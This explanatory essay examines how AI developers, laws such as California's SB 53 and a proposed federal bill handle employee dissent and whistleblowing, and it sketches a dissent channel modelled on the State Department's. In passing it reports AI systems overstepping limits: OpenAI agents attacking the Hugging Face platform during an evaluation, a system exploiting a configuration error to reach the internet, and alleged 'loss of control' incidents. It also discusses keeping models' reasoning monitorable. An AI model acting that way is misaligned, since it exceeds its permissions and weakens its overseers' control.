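Under SB 53, an employee in California can have legal protection without naming a broken rule, but only if the danger is specific and enormous. The law probably doesn't protect an employee who believes a chatbot will make thousands of people slightly more isolated, though that is a serious objection to a product. It probably also doesn't protect someone who thinks the company's whole strategy will make a catastrophe more likely in ten years, unless they can describe the danger concretely.

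Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures. According to AIWI, they must send the person who made the report monthly updates during an investigation, report on whistleblowing to officers and directors every quarter, notify employees of their rights every year, and provide a separate way to escalate reports about senior leaders. AIWI found none of these four commitments in OpenAI's policy, but noted that OpenAI may still carry them out.

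The monthly update is the closest SB 53 comes to a duty to reply. Having to write to an employee every month makes it harder for a company to ignore a report. But the update covers the status of an investigation, so an employee could receive one every month without learning why the company considers a decision safe.

OpenAI's policy lets all its personnel use the anonymous line, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company treats every employee as covered by SB 53. But opening the line to everyone doesn't change whom the act protects in court. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought. A designer or salesperson who notices a danger may therefore be covered by OpenAI's policy but not by the act.

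Anthropic's public documents do not make clear which channel an employee should use for a concern under SB 53. The company describes the RSP as its voluntary safety policy and says it complies with the act through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But the anonymous line on its Transparency Hub is specifically for RSP violations. An unpublished policy may cover other concerns. Many concerns would fall under both documents, so the gap may rarely matter in practice.

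### The federal bill

Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for the AI industry. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover current and former employees of AI companies and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law in developing or using AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety.

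Grassley's bill would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back, with double the lost pay. An engineer could raise a danger with a manager first and still be protected, which would be a real change. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation, do not protect employees who report only inside their company.

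In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a letter from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee with jurisdiction over the bill. In late September 2026 he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

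In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that Congress should expand the current proposals. They cite a June 2024 open letter in which AI company employees complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Koch also leads AIWI, so his views and AIWI's ratings are not independent.

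The bill's provision on dangers would partly address that complaint, since a company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any law. It would not cover an employee who thinks the company is taking on too much risk overall but cannot point to a specific danger. A law protecting every such opinion would face the objection that federal executives raised in 2003 about managers' lawful decisions. None of these protections would require a company to answer the employee's argument.

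### A launch after two weeks of testing

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer is testing a new model before its release. The company has scheduled two weeks of tests, but the researcher thinks the model needs six, because serious faults in earlier models often took a month to appear. No law, company policy or public commitment sets a minimum testing period. The heads of research, safety and product have discussed and agreed to the schedule. The researcher has argued in meetings for more time and lost.

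The disagreement can be made fairly precise. Suppose, for illustration, that testers find a certain kind of serious fault at random, after four weeks on average. The chance of missing it is then e<sup>−2/4</sup>, or about 61%, in two weeks of testing and e<sup>−6/4</sup>, or about 22%, in six. Other researchers could estimate the real average from the records of earlier models. Whether the lower chance is worth a month's delay is a judgement for the company's leaders, who must also weigh the harm the fault could do and the drawbacks of waiting.

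At OpenAI this would count as an AI Safety Concern, because the policy lists gaps in launch processes as an example. The researcher could take it to Compliance, which would consult experts and ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. If the three executives had never seen the estimate of 61%, Compliance would have good reason to escalate. If they had seen it and accepted the risk, Compliance could conclude that the right people had decided and close the review. The researcher would therefore do better to ask whether the executives saw the estimate than to argue that two weeks is too short.

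At Anthropic, the objection would not belong on the line for RSP violations, since nobody has broken a commitment. The researcher could post in the general forum or try to persuade the executives informally. The researcher might also be tempted to find a loosely worded sentence about testing in the RSP and report a violation of it. That might get the Responsible Scaling Officer's attention, but the question would then be whether the company had complied with that sentence, which it could have done even if two weeks is too short.

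The State Department's channel accepts only disagreements about foreign policy, so its column in the table shows what the researcher would get if an AI developer adopted the same rules for launches.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | State Department's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covered, as an AI Safety Concern | Outside the RSP reporting policy; fits the general forum | Covered, as disagreement with a lawful decision |
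| Addressee | Compliance, which may escalate it as far as a board committee | Not published for the forum | Policy Planning Staff, with copies to the Secretary and other senior officials |
| Deadline | None stated | None published for the forum | Acknowledgement in two working days; reply normally in 30 to 60 |
| Reply | Notice that the review has ended; the outcome "to the extent appropriate" | None publicly promised for the forum | A substantive reply |
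| Anonymity | Available through the Integrity Line | Available for RSP reports; not specified for the forum | None; the author signs |
| Reprisal | Prohibited if the concern is in good faith | Prohibited for RSP reports; general assurance for the other channels | Prohibited; the Inspector General can investigate |
| Record | Compliance tracks the concern; no public figures | Quarterly board updates under the RSP reporting policy; nothing published on the forum | Copies go to named officials and the message is filed; no public figures |

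Under the State Department's rules, the researcher could expect senior leaders to receive the argument and someone to answer it. OpenAI offers anonymity, which the State Department does not, and a review by people who may not have made the decision. Anthropic publicly promises the least for this objection, although its forum could be the fastest of the three if the right person read it.

The State Department's deadline for replying would be far too long for a launch. If the researcher objected on the first day of testing, a normal reply would come four to ten weeks after the tests ended. OpenAI could act within a day, but it has not committed to acting before the release. None of the three procedures delays the launch while someone considers the objection.

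The law would probably not help the researcher either. The researcher may well belong to the group that SB 53 protects, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The researcher might meet that standard if the first week of tests had shown the model helping someone design a biological weapon. But the tests have found nothing so far, and the researcher's complaint is that two weeks is too short to find out whether such a danger exists.

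## Whether a dissent channel could work inside an AI developer

The case for giving AI developers something like the Dissent Channel depends on five claims: that employees have important judgements that do not reach decision-makers, that they would put those judgements in a memo if the company had a channel for it, that leaders would take the memo seriously, that an answer would arrive in time to matter, and that the benefits would outweigh the leaks, lawsuits and delays the channel might cause.

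Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a channel through which an AI company must give a reasoned reply to an employee who disagrees with a lawful decision. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, of June 2024, comes closest. In it, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but they did not ask for a reply. Any design for an AI company must therefore be inferred mostly from the channels at the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), though AI employees and commentators have called for a few of the elements.

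### What employees know and leaders may not

The 2024 letter followed a scandal at OpenAI. In May of that year, news broke that the company was pressing departing employees to sign sweeping promises not to criticise it, or else lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

Some of the people leaving that spring had policy disagreements. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He also complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of its total. Leike's case shows that the disagreements were serious, but not that they failed to reach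 anyone, since he had been arguing with the leadership itself.

Resignations in 2026 raise the same difficulty. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", in a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had by then dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks (*‘They’re playing with our lives’*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its leaders had made that choice deliberately and almost certainly knew that some employees would object.

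A better example of a judgement that might not reach senior leaders comes from another former Anthropic employee, who led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who believe Anthropic is better than its competitors can easily justify compromises that keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. He accuses nobody of breaking a rule, and he describes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as driven by immense care for the world. A hotline for violations would not cover his complaint, which is a policy disagreement about a pattern across many decisions, each of which may look reasonable to the executive making it.

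But Zarkesh became much surer of his view after he left, in hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. If he had written a dissent message while he worked there, it would probably have been more tentative and easier for his managers to answer.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers also signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for regulating the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all employees at such companies.

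The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried about the pace. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, so it does little to show that nobody at the top had heard those worries. The signatories also asked for something that no company could grant.

The strongest evidence of a gap between employees and executives is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios article published on 24 November 2026 (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

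These sources were anonymous and were not a random sample of the staff. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us". An executive reading the article would learn that many employees were frightened. The article does not report which test results had frightened them or what each of them would do instead, but a signed memo could.

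### The researchers who already get a hearing

The best argument against a formal channel is that AI companies already listen to their researchers because they need to keep them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), also for Axios, describes a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, who challenge executives and criticise company strategy online. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also came to support a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring this about. A spokesperson said the company's policy positions followed from what it was seeing in its own technology.

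Amodei uses job candidates' bargaining power to influence Anthropic's competitors. Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Few diplomats have had this kind of influence, because the State Department has no competitor trying to hire them.

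However, the influence belongs to people whom competitors want to hire. A contractor who checks a chatbot's answers, or a salesperson who hears how customers misuse the product, has very little. When a company gives way to a star researcher, it may be responding to the threat of losing them rather than to their argument.

Employees can also only object to what they know about. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have let the government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary proved to a single court in Washington that there was an imminent risk, and each order would have lapsed after 45 days. Wiblin complains in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that promoting the bill in private made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the draft leaked and people criticised it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that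 restricted the states. Its employees might have found that weakness earlier if they had seen the text.

Informal dissent works best when a senior person is already sympathetic. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in 2026, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking Google not to let its models be used for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. Employees with an equally good argument but no such ally would not have known where to send it.

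The channel would therefore most help people who are not well known raise subjects that the press is not already covering. It should be open to all employees and contractors, as the NRC's procedure is, and it should cover the company's lobbying as well as its models. Both suggestions are inferences, and covering lobbying would work only if the company told its staff what it was lobbying for.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

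Even employees with something important to say might not sign their names to it. Most private-sector employees in the United States work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Employees of AI companies may also own or expect to receive shares worth more than their salaries.

Shares can give employees a reason to keep quiet or the financial security to dissent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in its approach to safety, gave up his equity by refusing to sign the departure agreement, according to AIWI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and nearly all of its 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. A researcher who already owns a few million dollars' worth of shares can risk annoying the chief executive more easily than one who joined last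 spring and is still waiting to receive most of hers.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

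The three had argued openly for months that AI models should keep writing out their reasoning in a form that people can monitor. Balesni posted a link to a proposal by Greenblatt in an internal chat channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had also said in a public post that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the post.

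Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that each of the three gives a different explanation for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Balesni says it was because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it was because she had accessed an executive's email, although OpenAI had given her permission to do so for recruiting and she had asked it to end that access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing.

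On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source of the leak and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that until the previous week employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", but that their former colleagues were now afraid and had to guess what was allowed. Balesni went further in his own post, saying OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interest of OpenAI as a corporation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

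OpenAI denied it the next day. Its research leaders said in a statement, which Financial Express printed in full, that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, but they did not specify the breach. They agreed with the three that models' reasoning must remain open to monitoring.

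Outsiders cannot tell from this whether OpenAI punished dissent. Its account may be true. OpenAI has a right to protect its designs, it cannot inspect auto-deleted messages, and its leaders had tolerated the same three people's criticism for months. But the differing explanations and the lack of anything in writing are also what one would expect from a pretext. Korbak says he was given no specific examples to rebut, whereas Arthur Purcell had them when he challenged his bad ratings in Melbourne.

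The uncertainty itself harms the people still working at OpenAI. Understanding AI observes that a company that had retaliated would deny it, so the denial cannot reassure them much. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, and fewer than eight weeks after the dismissals, more than two dozen people talked to Axios about the two companies' unreleased models. But they spoke to a reporter anonymously, as officers in Saigon did when their superiors blocked their cables.

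### A promise that would cost something to break

A dissent channel would have only partly protected the three. Balesni's August proposal would have made a good dissent message, and OpenAI would have owed him a written answer. Both sides would now have a dated record of the disagreement and the company's response. But a rule protecting dissent messages would not have covered Balesni's chats with Greenblatt or Korbak's with METR, and OpenAI says the handling of sensitive information was the whole issue.

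Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to remedy this by setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take the company very little effort and leave less room for honest mistakes and pretexts.

Even with clear rules, employees would wonder whether the company meant them. thezvi argues that OpenAI can undo the damage only with signals that are costly or credible for some other reason. No company has made dissenters such an offer, but an employment contract could say that if the company dismisses someone within two years of a dissent, the person's shares continue to vest for another year unless an independent reviewer upholds the dismissal. The reviewer would see the confidential evidence and publish only the conclusion. OpenAI could then have kept the breach of trust private, and its employees would have known that someone with no stake had reviewed it.

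People who expected to lose their jobs might file a dissent as insurance. The reviewer could disregard any dissent that an employee filed after learning of an investigation. Some abuse would probably remain, but AI developers pay researchers so much that giving a year's shares to the occasional undeserving employee would cost them relatively little.

A company could also let dissenters stay anonymous through a surrogate, as the NRC does, though in a small team this would hide little.

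### A chief executive is not a Secretary of State

A Secretary of State who agrees with a dissent often cannot act on it, because the President decides. John Kerry agreed with much of the Syria memo, but the strikes it called for never happened. The chief executive of an AI company can usually postpone a launch or add a month of testing on their own authority, so a dissenter there is writing to someone with much more power to act.

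He also has more reasons to say no. The Secretary can spend a month considering an arms sale without losing control of foreign policy to a competing department. An AI company that waits a month may lose customers and researchers to a competitor that didn't. Zarkesh describes this pressure, and people who sincerely believe their competitors are more dangerous will feel it most. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November 2026. A columnist summarised in The Week compares it with Facebook, which went public in 2012 and kept talking about its mission of connecting people while it added harmful tricks to keep them scrolling.

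The comparison is only a warning, and both companies have recently delayed work for safety. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of its systems exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as Infobae reports. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. So their leaders will delay work when they are convinced of a danger. An incident, a failed test or a security gap seems to have convinced them in these cases, and nobody has shown that a colleague's written argument could convince them too.

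Competition matters most for the largest disagreements. Suppose an employee writes that the company should stop trying to build systems that can improve themselves. The chief executive can answer that competitors would carry on, and the employee can't refute this. It would be more useful for the chief executive to say what the company would do if its competitors agreed to stop too, and what it is doing to get such an agreement. Pachocki argued publicly on 22 November for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, so at least one senior person at OpenAI has begun to answer this way. On smaller questions, such as how long to test a model, the company can act alone, so its leaders have less excuse for citing competitors.

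### Should the board read dissents?

When a dissent is about the chief executive's own decision, the obvious second reader is the board of directors, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. But a board that learns of a danger from one employee can do little if nearly all the others support the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, who had allegedly misled its members. According to Transformer, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, and he returned.

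The inquiry into Altman that followed gave employees no way to share information confidentially with investigators, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. Approaching the board informally can also be dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company used a pretext and really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi finds this credible, though OpenAI was reported at the time to have accused him of leaking. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a memo shared at board level, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. If every dissent went to the board automatically, employees would not have to explain why they had gone over their manager's head.

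Directors seldom meet, many know less about AI than the dissenter, and those of a listed company also have to consider the shareholders. It would therefore be a mistake to have them decide how long to test a model. A sensible arrangement, inferred from the role of the Open Forum's chair at the State Department, would be to send a board committee a copy of every dissent and reply. The executive responsible for the decision would write the reply. If the dissenter thought the reply missed the point, the committee could send it back once.

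The committee could probably handle the volume. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees dissented as often as the State Department's do, they would send about two messages a year. AI researchers are used to arguing and might send ten times as many, but 20 messages a year would still be manageable.

The company could also have outsiders check the facts in a dissent, as an NRC panel does. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) and promised them "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a dissenter claimed that the company's monitoring missed a certain kind of deception, one of these groups could test the claim.

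Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluator Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms would be enough for a dissent channel, because the executive and the board are the people who most need to know whether the dissenter is right.

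### Answering before the launch

The State Department normally replies to a dissent within 30 to 60 working days. If an OpenAI employee had objected to the company's next release on 2 October 2026, the day after the pause in training ended, a reply on that timetable would have been due between mid-November and Christmas. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and began offering another version of Sol in ChatGPT six days later (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026), so the reply could easily have come after both launches.

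Thirty working days is quick enough for many dissents that are not about a launch. The dispute over whether models should write out their reasoning lasted for months, as did Anthropic's work on its federal bill.

For a launch, the company needs a shorter deadline for replying, perhaps five working days, with a fuller answer to follow. The researcher who wanted six weeks of testing and got two could then object on the first day of testing and have an answer a week before the release. Five days is a guess, and a rushed reply may be poor. But the executives have presumably considered the main risks before setting a launch date. If they cannot explain within a week why they accept those risks, they may not have considered them carefully, which is important for the dissenter to know.

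The NRC's experience with objections to drafts suggests that an even better time to present objections would be when executives approve a launch. An AI company could attach any unresolved objection, and the answer to it, to the approval document, so that whoever signs it sees both.

The deadline should also apply before training and internal use, not only before public release. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and involved models that OpenAI had not released. An employee who could object only to public launches could not have objected to that evaluation through the channel.

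Someone will want to stop the launch while the company considers the objection. As with an arms sale, a senior person has to decide when to wait, and much depends on whether the step can be undone. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can keep a copy permanently. A former OpenAI safety lead argued in October 2026 for much more waiting than this, saying that releases should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as nuclear power plants do (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

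### Leaks and lawsuits

A file of dissents would contain some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, because a good memo against a new model design would have to describe the design. When Anthropic recently gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, it told employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

Leaked criticism can hurt the company in other ways. After the Axios report of 24 November, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees sounding the alarm. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading the same day, according to IBTimes UK, although nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

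But the employees behind that report acted without a dissent channel. Whether a channel would lead to more leaks depends mostly on whether authors circulate their memos for signatures, as the Syria and travel-ban dissenters did.

Employees will sometimes want a signed public letter anyway, because it shows them who else agrees. In the Pentagon dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote in an open letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, that the government was trying to divide the companies and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Employees could not have learned this from a memo to one company's chief executive. The Cambodia letter of 1970 served a similar purpose, and a company that set up a private channel hoping to end open letters would be disappointed.

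Lawsuits are a more serious problem, because they threaten the duty to reply. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The State Department refused such demands for decades on the grounds that it was still deliberating, but a company cannot. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A memo in which an employee predicted one of those incidents would be excellent evidence for the state, and so would a reply dismissing the prediction. Any competent company lawyer will therefore advise executives to reply vaguely or by telephone.

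AI employees already argue about safety in chat channels that a court can search, so a company will have some incriminating documents with or without a dissent channel. A dissent channel would also put the company's reasons on file, which could help it if the reasons were good. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk by keeping dissents and replies out of some lawsuits, as most American states do with the records of hospital committees that review doctors' mistakes. Nobody seems to have suggested this for AI companies, and a serious drawback is that people harmed by a model could not use the best proof that the company had known of the danger.

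### A channel for show

A dissent channel could also do harm by drawing arguments away from places where more people would read them, as Wayne Merry believes the State Department's did with his essay on Russia. When Balesni raised his concern in a chat channel, two dozen colleagues could read it at once, including the chief scientist. If his manager had told him to use the proper form instead, he would have lost most of that audience.

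Authors should therefore be free to post a dissent and its reply for all employees to read, after removing secrets. There is some demand for this, since Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to share their letter widely inside the company. Posting the reply would also make a lazy one embarrassing, because colleagues who understood the subject would see it.

A company could set up a channel mainly to impress people. Hannah Gurman's criticism that the State Department's channel does more to contain dissent than to spread it could also apply to a company that answers every memo politely and changes nothing. An AI company would also be tempted to use a channel for recruiting. If a few candidates told competitors they had joined Anthropic for its dissent channel, every developer might soon have one, and job applicants could not tell the good ones from the bad.

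It would help if an AI developer published totals of the kind the State Department could compile from its dissent files. If a small company received only two dissents in a year, even totals might identify someone, so it could report every three years instead. An outside assessor could read the files and check whether the replies addressed the arguments, which totals would not show.

If an AI company published its duty to reply to dissents, Congress could also protect employees who reported a breach of that duty. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a set of proposed protections under which an AI company could not stop its employees from telling the government that it had violated its public commitments. An employee whose dissent went unanswered could then report the company for breaking its promise to reply, even if the decision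 the employee objected to had broken no rule.
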